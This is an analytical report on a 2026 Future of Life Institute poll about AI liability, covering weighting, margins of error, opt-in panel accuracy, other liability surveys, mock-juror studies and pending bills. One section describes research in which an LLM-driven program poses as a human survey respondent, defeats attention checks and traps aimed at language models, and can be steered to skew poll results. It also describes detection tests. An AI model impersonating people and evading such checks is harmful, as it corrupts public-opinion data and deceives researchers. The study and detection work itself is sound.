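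The Future of Life Institute's poll report quotes 19 agreement scores for individual items, and 18 match the questionnaire's published results. The exception is the principle that it should be possible to determine why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. The report gives 77% agreement, but the published results are 64% strong agreement and 11% mild agreement, or 75%. Rounding could explain at most one point of the difference. The error is small and doesn't change the conclusion.

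The score for honesty is more misleading. The Future of Life Institute lists it as 83% in the report's section on accountability, but that result comes from question 27, which showed the principle under the heading on human control. When respondents saw it under the accountability heading, the result was 76%. The institute doesn't mention the 76% result or that it asked about the principle twice. It is also odd that the report puts the principle under accountability, since the declaration itself puts it under human control.

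The report also omits all agreement scores for two of the five themes, concentration of power and personal liberty. Concentration of power had the lowest average agreement in the survey, 69%, so the report makes agreement look slightly higher than the full results do.

In the launch press release, Hardin ranks the principles by win rate but reports their agreement percentages. Hardin calls human control the "most popular" principle, with 83% agreement, and protecting children from exploitation the second most popular, with 77%. By agreement, the most popular principle was people's authority to understand and override AI systems, at 85%, and protecting children from exploitation tied for sixth with three others, including criminal penalties for executives. Hardin should have given the win rates of 70% and 69%, or ranked the principles by agreement.

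None of the eight accountability items reached the "eight in ten" in the subheading of FLI's poll report. The only figure above 80% in the report's accountability section is the 83% for honesty, an item that covers how companies describe their products and doesn't mention harm.

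## Who answered and how precise the figures are

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports a margin of error of 4.7 points for the February survey, which is wide for a sample of 1,004 people. FLI counted some respondents much more heavily than others, so the survey is about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. That margin is still far too small to explain a lead of 72% to 15%.

### From web panels to weighted results

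FLI's web panels were probably opt-in. FLI does not explain how it decided which panel members were likely voters. The published questionnaire asks whether people voted in 2020 and 2024 but not whether they intend to vote again. FLI may have relied on those answers, on the panels' own records or on a question it did not publish. After weighting, 95% of the sample had voted in 2024 and 89% in 2020, so the results are a poor guide to the views of Americans who rarely vote.

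Among those who voted in 2024, 50% reported voting for Trump and 48% for Harris, which matches the election result. FLI weighted the answers to produce this match, so it is not evidence that the panels were representative. The 2020 vote is a slightly better test because FLI did not weight by it. Respondents recalled voting for Biden over Trump by 50% to 48%, compared with the actual result of 51% to 47%. But most people stick with one party, so a sample weighted to the 2024 result was unlikely to miss the 2020 result by much.

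The Future of Life Institute used attention checks in its weighting, including questions about fictional politicians and policies, according to its poll report. For example, a pollster might ask whether people have a favorable view of a senator who does not exist. Careful respondents will say they have never heard of the senator, while someone who clicks at random will often give an opinion.

Asking people about things that almost nobody has done identifies many careless respondents. In November 2024, Pew Research Center asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about four such things, including visiting the International Space Station and using Fizzypress, a social network Pew had invented. Pew removed the 18% who claimed to have done at least one, which reduced the share of the weighted sample that answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions from 7% to 1%.

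FLI apparently kept the people who failed its checks and gave them less weight. It has not published the checks, how many people failed or how much it reduced their weight. If 10% failed and FLI halved their weight, they would still make up about 5% of the weighted sample, close to the share that may have clicked "strongly disagree" throughout the second half of the ratings.

### What FLI did not disclose

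In its code of ethics for pollsters, AAPOR asks members to disclose who conducted a survey, who supplied the panel, how they calculated the weights and where the population targets came from. FLI published the wording of its AI questions, the dates, the sample size and the traits it weighted by. It did not name the panel supplier, define "likely voter", or give the weighting formula or the source of its targets.

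Other pollsters disclose most of this in a few lines. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, also used opt-in panels. The top of its questionnaire names Cint, Dynata and Prodege as suppliers and gives a response rate of 7.9% and weights ranging from 0.13 to 2.36. That range shows that no respondent counted as more than 2.36 people, whereas readers of FLI's poll can't rule out that some respondents counted as five or ten.

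Tavern Research conducted the survey with FLI, but neither the published questionnaire nor the poll report names the firm. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), from a January survey of 2,830 likely voters, has the same layout as FLI's documents and describes its method in the same words, including the variable names "potus 2024 and birth_year". This does not show that the AI Policy Institute had any part in FLI's survey, since a shared contractor or shared software would explain the match.

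### Why 1,004 people count as 435

A margin of error shows how far a result might stray from the true figure because chance decided who was in the sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin for a simple random sample of n people, in which a share p gives a certain answer, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%, and pollsters normally report that figure. For 1,004 people it is 3.1 points. FLI reports 4.7. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect, the factor by which weighting has increased the sampling variance:

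design effect = (4.7 ÷ 3.1)² ≈ 2.3

Dividing the sample of 1,004 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 435. This assumes that FLI adjusted its margin of error for weighting in the standard way. FLI has not explained its method, but without some adjustment the margin would have been 3.1 percentage points.

Weighting reduces precision because the result depends more on the answers of heavily weighted people. If the weights average 1, the design effect is roughly 1 plus their variance. Suppose half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The variance is 0.25, the design effect is 1.25, and the sample is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 800.

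YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026), a survey of 1,131 adults, provides a check on the formula because it reports the standard deviation of its weights, 0.951. Squaring that and adding 1 gives a design effect of 1.9, and so a margin of error of 4.0 points, which matches the 4 points YouGov reports. For FLI's survey, the same formula implies a standard deviation of about 1.14, so its weights were more uneven than YouGov's.

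FLI's design effect is also high compared with those of other surveys. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from June, had almost the same number of respondents but a margin of error of 4.2 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a probability-based panel in February and March, reports a design effect of 1.68. Marquette Law School (2024) reports 1.3 for a national poll of 1,005 adults.

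| Survey | Respondents | Margin (points) | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, February 2026 | 1,004 | 4.7 | 2.3 (calculated) | 435 |
| YouGov, January 2026 | 1,131 | 4 | 1.9 (calculated) | 595 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 4.2 | 1.8 (calculated) | 545 |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 2,830 | 2.4 | 1.7 (calculated) | 1,670 |
| Annenberg, February-March 2026 | 1,330 | 3.5 | 1.68 (published) | 790 |
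| Marquette, June 2024 | 1,005 | 3.5 | 1.3 (published) | 775 |

Marquette got nearly 80% more information than FLI from a sample one person larger. This may be because FLI's respondents differed more from the electorate before weighting, or because more of them failed the attention checks. The AI Policy Institute's June results show how much weighting can change the makeup of a sample in this type of survey. Only 823 of the 1,007 respondents (82%) got the follow-up question for people who had voted in 2024, but voters made up 95% of the weighted sample. Weighting had apparently cut the share of non-voters from 18% to 5%. FLI does not publish the equivalent count.

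With an effective sample of 435, the margin of error is 4.2 points for the 72%, which gives a range of roughly 68% to 76%, and 3.4 points for the 15% who chose Statement B. The 57-point lead has a larger margin, about 7 points, because chance can raise one figure while lowering the other, so the lead could be anywhere from 50 to 64 points.

These margins matter more when the 72% is compared with a similar figure from another poll. If the other survey is no more precise than FLI's, a gap of up to about 6 points could be due to chance, even if both asked exactly the same question.

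### The margin for Trump voters

FLI's claim that left and right agree is less precise because it depends on smaller groups. Trump voters made up about 47.5% of the weighted sample. If they made up the same share of the people interviewed, and weighting reduced precision as much for them as for everyone else, their effective sample was about 207. The 73% of them who chose the declaration's side on the overall vision then has a margin of error of 6 points, for a range of 67% to 79%. FLI may have interviewed fewer Trump voters and given their answers more weight. With only 350 interviews and the same design effect, the margin would be about 7 points, still leaving a clear majority on the declaration's side.

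On the same assumptions, the 89% for Harris voters has a margin of about 4 points. The gap between the two groups was 16 points, with a margin of 7 to 8 points, so the true gap was probably between 9 and 23 points. The difference, which FLI called slight, is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

### How accurate opt-in panels are

All these margins assume that participants were selected at random, but people choose to join an opt-in panel. Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that the probability of selecting any given person for such a sample is unknown. For this reason, the survey firm Researchscape considers a theoretical margin of error inapplicable to its own non-probability samples. If people who sign up for surveys think differently about AI from people of the same age, race, education and vote who don't, a bigger sample will shrink the margin of error without correcting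 that bias.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* provides the best evidence on the size of such errors. In summer 2021, Pew put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 people each, three from opt-in sources and three from probability-based panels. It weighted all six the same way, then compared the results with government data on 28 subjects, including voting, health, work and family life.

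The opt-in samples missed the official figures by 5.8 points on average, and the probability-based panels by 2.6. The opt-in errors averaged 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, about twice the overall opt-in average. The opt-in samples did better on one subject, turnout in the 2020 election, where two of the three came within a point of the true figure while the probability-based panels overestimated it by 8 or 9 points. Random recruitment does not guarantee accuracy. In a 2026 interview, Pew Research Center acknowledged that some probability-based election polls had been "way off" because of poor weighting.

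Pew did not name its opt-in suppliers, and some suppliers are more accurate than others. Enns, Goranson and colleagues, writing for the survey company Verasight, put Pew's questions to Verasight's own panel and reported that it was more accurate than all three of Pew's opt-in samples. Verasight has an interest in that result, but Pew's own opt-in samples also differed, with average errors ranging from 5.0 to 6.4 points. That variation is one reason to want to know which supplier FLI used.

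Pew's comparison applies only loosely to the 72%. It tested facts, such as whether people smoke, and no official record exists of what voters think about AI liability. The error on an opinion question could be larger or smaller than in Pew's comparison, and in either direction. If the poll overstated support for Statement A by 5.8 points, true support was about 66%.

Much of the opt-in error came from bogus respondents, who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward. Such respondents could affect FLI's results.

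One way is through the order of the statements, which FLI may not have rotated. In the 2024 test, Pew Research Center asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally. "Should not" was chosen by 43% when it came first and 34% when it came second. Rotating the answers would have given 38% or 39%, so always putting "should not" first would have added 4 or 5 points. Among people who passed Pew's trap questions, it would have added only about 2. If FLI used a fixed order, about 2 to 5 of the 72 points may be due to it.

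The other concerns the figures for Trump voters. Pew found that the respondents with the most obvious signs of bogus answers favored Trump over Harris by about 30 points. They probably chose the winner, because similar respondents in an earlier study had claimed by wide margins to have voted for Biden in 2020. Some of FLI's "Trump voters" may therefore not be Trump voters. If 10% of them were bogus and all of those chose Statement A, support for the overall vision among real Trump voters would be 70% instead of 73%.

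### AI systems that take surveys

Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but are much weaker against an AI system that reads everything. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys on its own, using OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program extracts each question from the web page and passes it to the model along with an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income and home state. It also keeps a record of previous answers, so an invented 88-year-old with three children does not later report driving them to football practice. It imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and makes and corrects typing mistakes.

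The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time. Westwood also showed that an operator could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that the work won an annual prize from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published it.

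Westwood had shown that an AI system could pass as a survey respondent, but not how many do so in practice. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that completing one survey from a link is much easier than remaining in a commercial panel, where an AI system would need a credible account and a consistent history over many surveys. They also objected that Westwood had withheld the program's code, so nobody could check the central results. The journal rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

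Prolific then paid for a study of how many survey responses come from bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. They flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and attributed these mostly to old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood, who had declined to take part, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detection tool.

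The most useful evidence is more recent and comes from university researchers who published their data. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that best told the two groups apart. One flagged typing that was unnaturally fast or evenly paced, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of these five tests.

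On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed the tests ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk, with 12% at Cint Theorem and 20% at Qualtrics. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, and the samples were small, at 76 to 205 respondents each. A sophisticated agent could also have passed. One whose designer knew the tests in full was never caught, but it took 22 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

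FLI's questions about fictional politicians would probably not have stopped an agent like Westwood's. Without the supplier's name, we cannot tell whether its panels were more like Prolific or Mechanical Turk. But if 12% of the weighted sample was AI and all of it chose Statement A, support for that statement would fall only from 72% overall to 68% among humans, against 17%. If 41% was AI, the highest rate in the study, humans would still have preferred Statement A by 53% to 25%.

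### How large an error would reverse the result

Chance cannot plausibly explain the 72% majority. The margin of error would reach 22 points, enough to include 50%, only if the effective sample were as small as about 16 people.

Fake or careless answers could have turned a real tie into 72% to 15% only if they made up 57% of the weighted sample and all favored Statement A. If they made up 44% and all favored Statement A, half of the real respondents would still have chosen Statement A, with the other half giving any other answer, including "not sure".

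Even if the answers were genuine, web panels might miss a certain kind of voter. These missing voters would have to make up 36% of the electorate to produce a tie, even if all of them preferred Statement B. If they were evenly divided, Statement B could not take the lead, however many of them there were.

The more likely errors are smaller, but they could all be in the same direction. Subtracting 4 points from the 72% for sampling, 6 for the average error of an opt-in panel and 5 for a fixed order leaves 57%, which is still a majority for Statement A but a much smaller one than FLI reported. This calculation is harsh because the three errors overlap and any of them might have lowered the result instead of raising it.

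## Other surveys that asked who should answer for AI harms

Few of the many polls on AI policy include questions about liability. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), an advocacy memo from one of the declaration's endorsers, lists more than 20 polls but mentions a question about lawsuits from only one. In that August 2024 poll, 77% of voters wanted election candidates to be able to sue to take down deceptive AI-generated content that uses their voice or likeness. A successful lawsuit of this kind would remove the content but might not compensate anyone.

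Most surveys that ask about liability come from groups that want stricter AI laws. Support ranges from 43% to 90%, and much of the variation seems to depend on the harm described and on whether respondents could easily say they were unsure.

The figure most similar to FLI's 72% comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online for the institute from 2 to 6 September 2023. According to the institute's announcement, 73% believed AI companies should be "held liable for harms from technology they create", and 11% believed they should not.

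The 73% in 2023 and the 72% in 2026 can't show whether opinion changed or held steady, because the questions offered different alternatives. The earlier question set liability against no liability, while FLI's alternative accepted liability for negligence and fraud.

In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 1,103 voters, dated 12 February 2024, 67% agreed that an AI company should be liable if someone uses a model it made to help create a virus, and 13% said it should not. This is a demanding test of support for company liability, because respondents could easily blame the person who made the virus instead. The published result doesn't show whether people would still blame a company that had tried hard to block such requests.

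### Damages or protection by Congress

Of the more recent survey questions, the one most like FLI's comes from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 adults, including 1,700 registered voters, that the Bullfinch Group ran from 6 to 11 September 2025. Respondents chose between two statements. The first was that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold developers, deployers or both liable for damages. The second was that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, for instance if their AI helped someone build a chemical weapon.

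Among registered voters, 62% chose damages, 20% chose protection and 18% were unsure. The figures for all adults were 59%, 20% and 21%.

The chemical weapon makes the second statement hard to choose, and the two statements aren't true opposites. A person could want compensation for bad medical advice and also want to protect a company from lawsuits over a weapon it never meant to help build. Even so, 20% of voters chose protection, more than the 15% who chose the milder Statement B in the February survey. If respondents had been comparing legal rules closely, protection from liability should have been less popular than Statement B. The surveys used different samples, which may explain some of the gap, but the result also suggests that people responded to the tone of each statement as much as to the rule in it.

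Demand Progress' wording comes closer than FLI's to the case of the careful company and the injured patient. "Faulty" describes the recommendation, not the company's conduct. A chatbot that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose has made a faulty recommendation, however many tests its maker ran, so a literal reader would let the patient collect damages. Other readers will have taken "faulty" to mean that somebody was at fault, and the question doesn't rule out that reading.

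### Harm to children

The highest figures come from questions about children. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports a September 2025 survey of 2,000 voting-age Americans, conducted with YouGov. In the survey, 90% of respondents agreed that families should have "the right to sue an AI company" whose products had contributed to a child's suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction. Agreement was 95% among Harris voters and 88% among Trump voters.

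The institute later endorsed the declaration. The institute's question sets a low bar for the family, since a product can contribute to a suicide without being the main cause. It also asks only about a right to sue. Families were already bringing such lawsuits, and someone can support their right to sue without thinking they should win.

The answer options also raised the figure. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, and only two of the 2,000 are recorded as having no opinion. In FLI's survey, 16% were unsure about the principle that developers and deployers should be liable. Excluding those respondents raises agreement from 73% to 87%, close to the institute's 90%.

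The same adjustment explains most of a much larger gap. The institute found that 90% of Americans thought AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do for patients and clients. FLI's item on professional duties, which used the term "fiduciary", had 66% agreement, or 86% when undecided respondents are excluded. FLI's item covered only AI that does professional work, so the two results would not necessarily match.

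In a second study by the institute, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) used a different polling company and different questions. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans in a national sample and in six states, five of them Republican-leaning. Nationally, about 80% of likely 2026 midterm voters wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children. The institute tried to word the questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry.

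### How much the kind of harm matters

Toscano and Stone also described five things an AI system might do and asked which ones the company should face consequences for. Support was 70% if the system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for giving a student incorrect study help.

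This is some of the best evidence on what voters mean when they say companies should be responsible for harm. The AI system made a mistake in the study-help case, but fewer than half of voters wanted to penalize its maker. Statement A in the liability pair, read literally, would make the company responsible there too. Many of the 72% who chose it were probably thinking of something more serious than a wrong homework answer.

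The five results are flawed, though, because the report's text describes them as support for holding companies liable, while its chart describes them as support for "major financial fines or penalties". A fine usually goes to the government, so the injured person may get nothing. A voter who opposes a major fine for bad study help might still want the company to refund the student's subscription.

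DOAR (2026), a consulting firm that advises lawyers on trials, found a similar level of support in a case like the teenager's. In its survey of 1,010 people eligible for jury service, two-thirds would hold a chatbot's owner responsible if the chatbot had played a part in a suicide. DOAR's press release doesn't give the question's exact wording. The firm is paid to predict how juries will behave, so it has less reason than a campaign group to want a particular answer.

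Older people in DOAR's survey were more likely to hold the companies responsible, and people who used AI regularly or knew more about it were less likely. If familiarity itself makes people more lenient, support for liability could fall as more of the public uses chatbots. A single survey can't show that familiarity has this effect, because younger people tend to use AI more, and people who already trusted the technology may have been the first to start using it.

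### What the questions leave out

A liability law has to set out who pays, for which harms and under what rule. The surveys are quite specific about the harms but vague about who should pay and under what rule.

| Survey | Who would pay | For what harm | Rule or remedy in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI companies | Any | "Liable" | 73% for, 11% against |
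| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | The company that made the model | A user creates a virus | "Liable" | 67% for, 13% against |
| Demand Progress, 2025 (voters) | Developers, deployers or both | Faulty recommendations | Damages, against protection by Congress | 62% to 20% |
| Institute for Family Studies, 2025 | An AI company | Suicide, exploitation, psychosis or addiction in a child | Right to sue | 90% for, 10% against |
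| Toscano and Stone, 2026 | AI companies | Harm to children | "Legally liable" | About 80% for |
| Toscano and Stone, 2026 | AI companies | Five scenarios | Major fines or penalties | 43% to 70% for |
| DOAR, 2026 | Companies that own chatbots | Suicide | Responsibility | About two-thirds for |

None of these results shows whether people favor negligence or strict liability, because none of the questions, as published, specifies whether the company took reasonable care. The questions also don't describe a conditional safe harbor, such as protection from liability for companies that pass an outside audit.

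The surveys also don't separate developers from deployers. "AI company" could mean the firm that trained a model or the hospital supplier that built a product on it. Demand Progress is the only sponsor that mentions deployers, and it joins them to developers with "and/or". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an academic study, asked people to rank who was most responsible in cases ranging from a wrong homework answer to a misinformation campaign. The options were the user, the AI system itself and "the AI system's developer or deployer", so this study didn't separate developers from deployers either.

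### How mock jurors divide the blame

In experiments, unlike in the polls, participants can learn what each person did before they assign blame. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and asked each to judge two of four accidents. The accidents involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

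The participants first learned a simplified version of negligence law, under which a party was at fault if it had been careless, the harm would not have happened without its actions, and the harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system.

Thirty-six percent of respondents gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one accident. A court can't do that, since an AI system isn't a legal person and has no money. So the researchers told all respondents that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

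Much of the AI's share of the blame did not go to the company. In 71 of the 97 verdicts in which participants had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. Some of these participants may have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for that, the company still avoided part of the blame in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

The sums can be large for a victim. One participant, judging the leaked manuscript, at first gave the author 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor who had used the AI 35% and the AI itself 15%. In the second round, the author had 25%, the company 30% and the editor 45%. Suppose the leak cost the author $100,000, and the law reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault and makes each defendant pay only its own share:

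- If the company had taken on the AI's 15%, the author would recover $90,000, of which the company would pay $55,000.
- Under the participant's second verdict, the author would recover $75,000 at most. The company would pay $30,000, and the other $45,000 would depend on whether the editor had the money.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who were careless with generative AI. Under that rule, the author could collect the full $75,000 from the company, which could then try to recover the editor's share. The rule would not restore the $15,000 that the author lost by taking on more of the blame.

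Few jurors adjusted their findings once they knew how fault would affect payment. The researchers taught most participants a rule under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payment, and showed them the resulting sums as they answered. Of 258 verdicts, 10 crossed the relevant threshold. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it might have to pay everything. On average, learning such a rule made a verdict on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four rules had a clear effect by itself.

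The most useful result for interpreting the 72% comes from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, which the researchers wrote so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Once the AI was excluded, participants who judged both cases assigned the company no fault in 93 of 106 verdicts (88%). People evidently don't blame a company just because its product was involved.

This does not mean the participants reject strict liability. They were applying a test of fault that the researchers had taught them, not choosing a law. Someone could find a company blameless and still think it should pay, because it can insure itself and spread the cost. The sample was also small and came from Prolific.

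Other experiments have looked at the person who relies on AI. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that American experiments suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation than for following it. Many lawyers had assumed that following AI was the legal risk. So what the user did with the advice matters to people, but the polls' questions about companies rarely mention it.

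### What current bills would do

Lawmakers have to be more precise than pollsters, and their proposals differ on the points that the surveys leave open.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, released an outline on 19 November 2026, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A third party here is someone who never chose to deal with the developer, such as a business whose computers an AI agent breaks into. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan, has a similar aim. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), it would ease the way for lawsuits by third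 parties against developers.

The surveys' closest case to this kind of harm was a rogue system that shuts down a power plant. In that case, 69% wanted penalties, which is a good sign for the bills' sponsors. But shutting down a power plant affects thousands of people, and support might be lower if the victim were a single company whose business was disrupted for a week.

Two proposals in the Senate treat AI more like an ordinary product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's AI LEAD Act would let injured people and attorneys general sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, among other grounds. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the deployer would sometimes be liable in the developer's place, for example if the developer is insolvent. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would instead require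 both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A voter who said "AI companies should be liable" could support either bill or both.

State legislators are also addressing who should be liable for AI harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill, would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially changed or deliberately misused the product. The legislature's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026) would stop companies from disclaiming liability for harmful chatbot answers. Colorado has already passed a law on part of this question. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in certain discrimination lawsuits over automated decisions, it divides fault between developers and deployers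 according to how much each was to blame.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also drafted a bill. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published in July, calls for strict liability, but only for developers of the most powerful models and only for catastrophes. A catastrophe must kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Deployers and users would be exempt. FLI argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a developer's laboratory, and that frontier AI resembles blasting or storing explosives, which can be dangerous even when people are careful.

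The bill is much narrower than Statement A. It would not help the patient with the wrong dose, who would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place. It also leaves out deployers, whom the declaration would make liable. A coalition can consistently ask for a special rule on disasters and ordinary rules for everything else, and under Statement A responsibility should be "even stronger" where the stakes are high. But the 72% is weak evidence of support for this bill.

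### The case for limiting liability

Among these surveys, support for protecting AI companies from liability was highest in Demand Progress' survey, at 20%. Politicians and companies have nevertheless proposed such protection, but none of the surveys came from a group that wants it.

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), which would give certain developers immunity from civil lawsuits. In return, a developer would have to be open about how it trained its model and what the model is meant to do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

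An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further on disasters. It would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met certain conditions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that these conditions included publishing safety and transparency reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could also comply by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. The bill was more generous to companies than Statement B because it would have protected a developer that was merely careless.

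Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed SB 3444, said that 90% of the people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Capitol Fax quotes the figure but not the question or the sample size. The figure probably overstates opposition to the bill, which would have exempted companies from only some lawsuits, and only if they met certain conditions. Someone who dislikes the idea of an exemption might accept one in exchange for safety rules, so a fair question would have had to mention those rules.

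SB 3444 was an OpenAI initiative, Cutinello reported for the Illinois news service The Daily Line. The company first defended the bill's approach by saying it would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Its rival Anthropic opposed the bill. In May, Miller (2026) reported in *It's just a bill* that OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate it did not support the safe harbor. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

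The more general argument for limits is that companies should be liable only for wrongdoing. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, made this argument against another Illinois bill that would have imposed strict liability. It said that AI systems fail unpredictably, so strict liability would expose companies to unlimited claims for harms nobody could have foreseen, and that laws on negligence and fraud already cover real misconduct. This position is close to Statement B without the safe harbors. At a hearing that Cutinello covered, another trade group said that imposing liability for the ideas an AI produces would violate the First Amendment.

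Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* makes a different argument about the cases where the public is least sympathetic to companies. Developers who fear lawsuits may make their chatbots refuse to talk to suicidal users, some of whom have nobody else to turn to. The article cites a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said that it had helped them avoid suicide. Such reports can't prove that the chatbot saved anyone, and they don't show how many other users a chatbot has harmed. But if the argument is right, a rule meant to protect vulnerable people could leave some of them worse off. The Institute for Family Studies did not mention this possibility in its question about the right to sue.

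## National surveys by universities and news organizations

Several universities and news organizations that were not promoting the declaration asked Americans about AI regulation in 2026. They found majorities for more regulation, some larger than any for the two liability items or the other five. Republicans were less dissatisfied than Democrats, largely because more of them thought the government had already done about enough. None of these results concerns lawsuits or compensation, so they bear on the declaration's call for guardrails but can't show what the 72% of voters meant by their answer.

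### Support for guardrails in random samples

Quinnipiac University ran two national telephone polls on AI. Its interviewers call random landline and cell phone numbers and read the questions aloud. The university published the first poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 March and the second, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives further results from the second.

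Two other organizations used probability-based panels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked its core questions in the spring and again in the summer. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes the AP-NORC results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds detail. CBS News used YouGov, whose panel is opt-in, for a poll in May.

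| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Sample | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, spring | 17 February-20 March | 1,330 adults | Probability-based panel | 3.5 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 19-23 March | 1,397 adults | Random phone numbers | 3.3 |
| CBS News (2026) | 13-15 May | 2,064 adults | YouGov panel | 2.7 |
| Annenberg, summer | 16 June-19 July | 1,320 adults | Probability-based panel | 3.5 |
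| Quinnipiac, September | 24-27 September | 1,202 adults | Random phone numbers | 3.5 |
| AP-NORC | 24-28 September | 2,140 adults | Probability-based panel | 2.9 |

The random samples in the table provide a check on the February survey. Bogus respondents have little to gain from a phone interview. If FLI's majorities had come mainly from bogus respondents, or from volunteers with unusual views on AI, the random samples should have shown much weaker support for guardrails.

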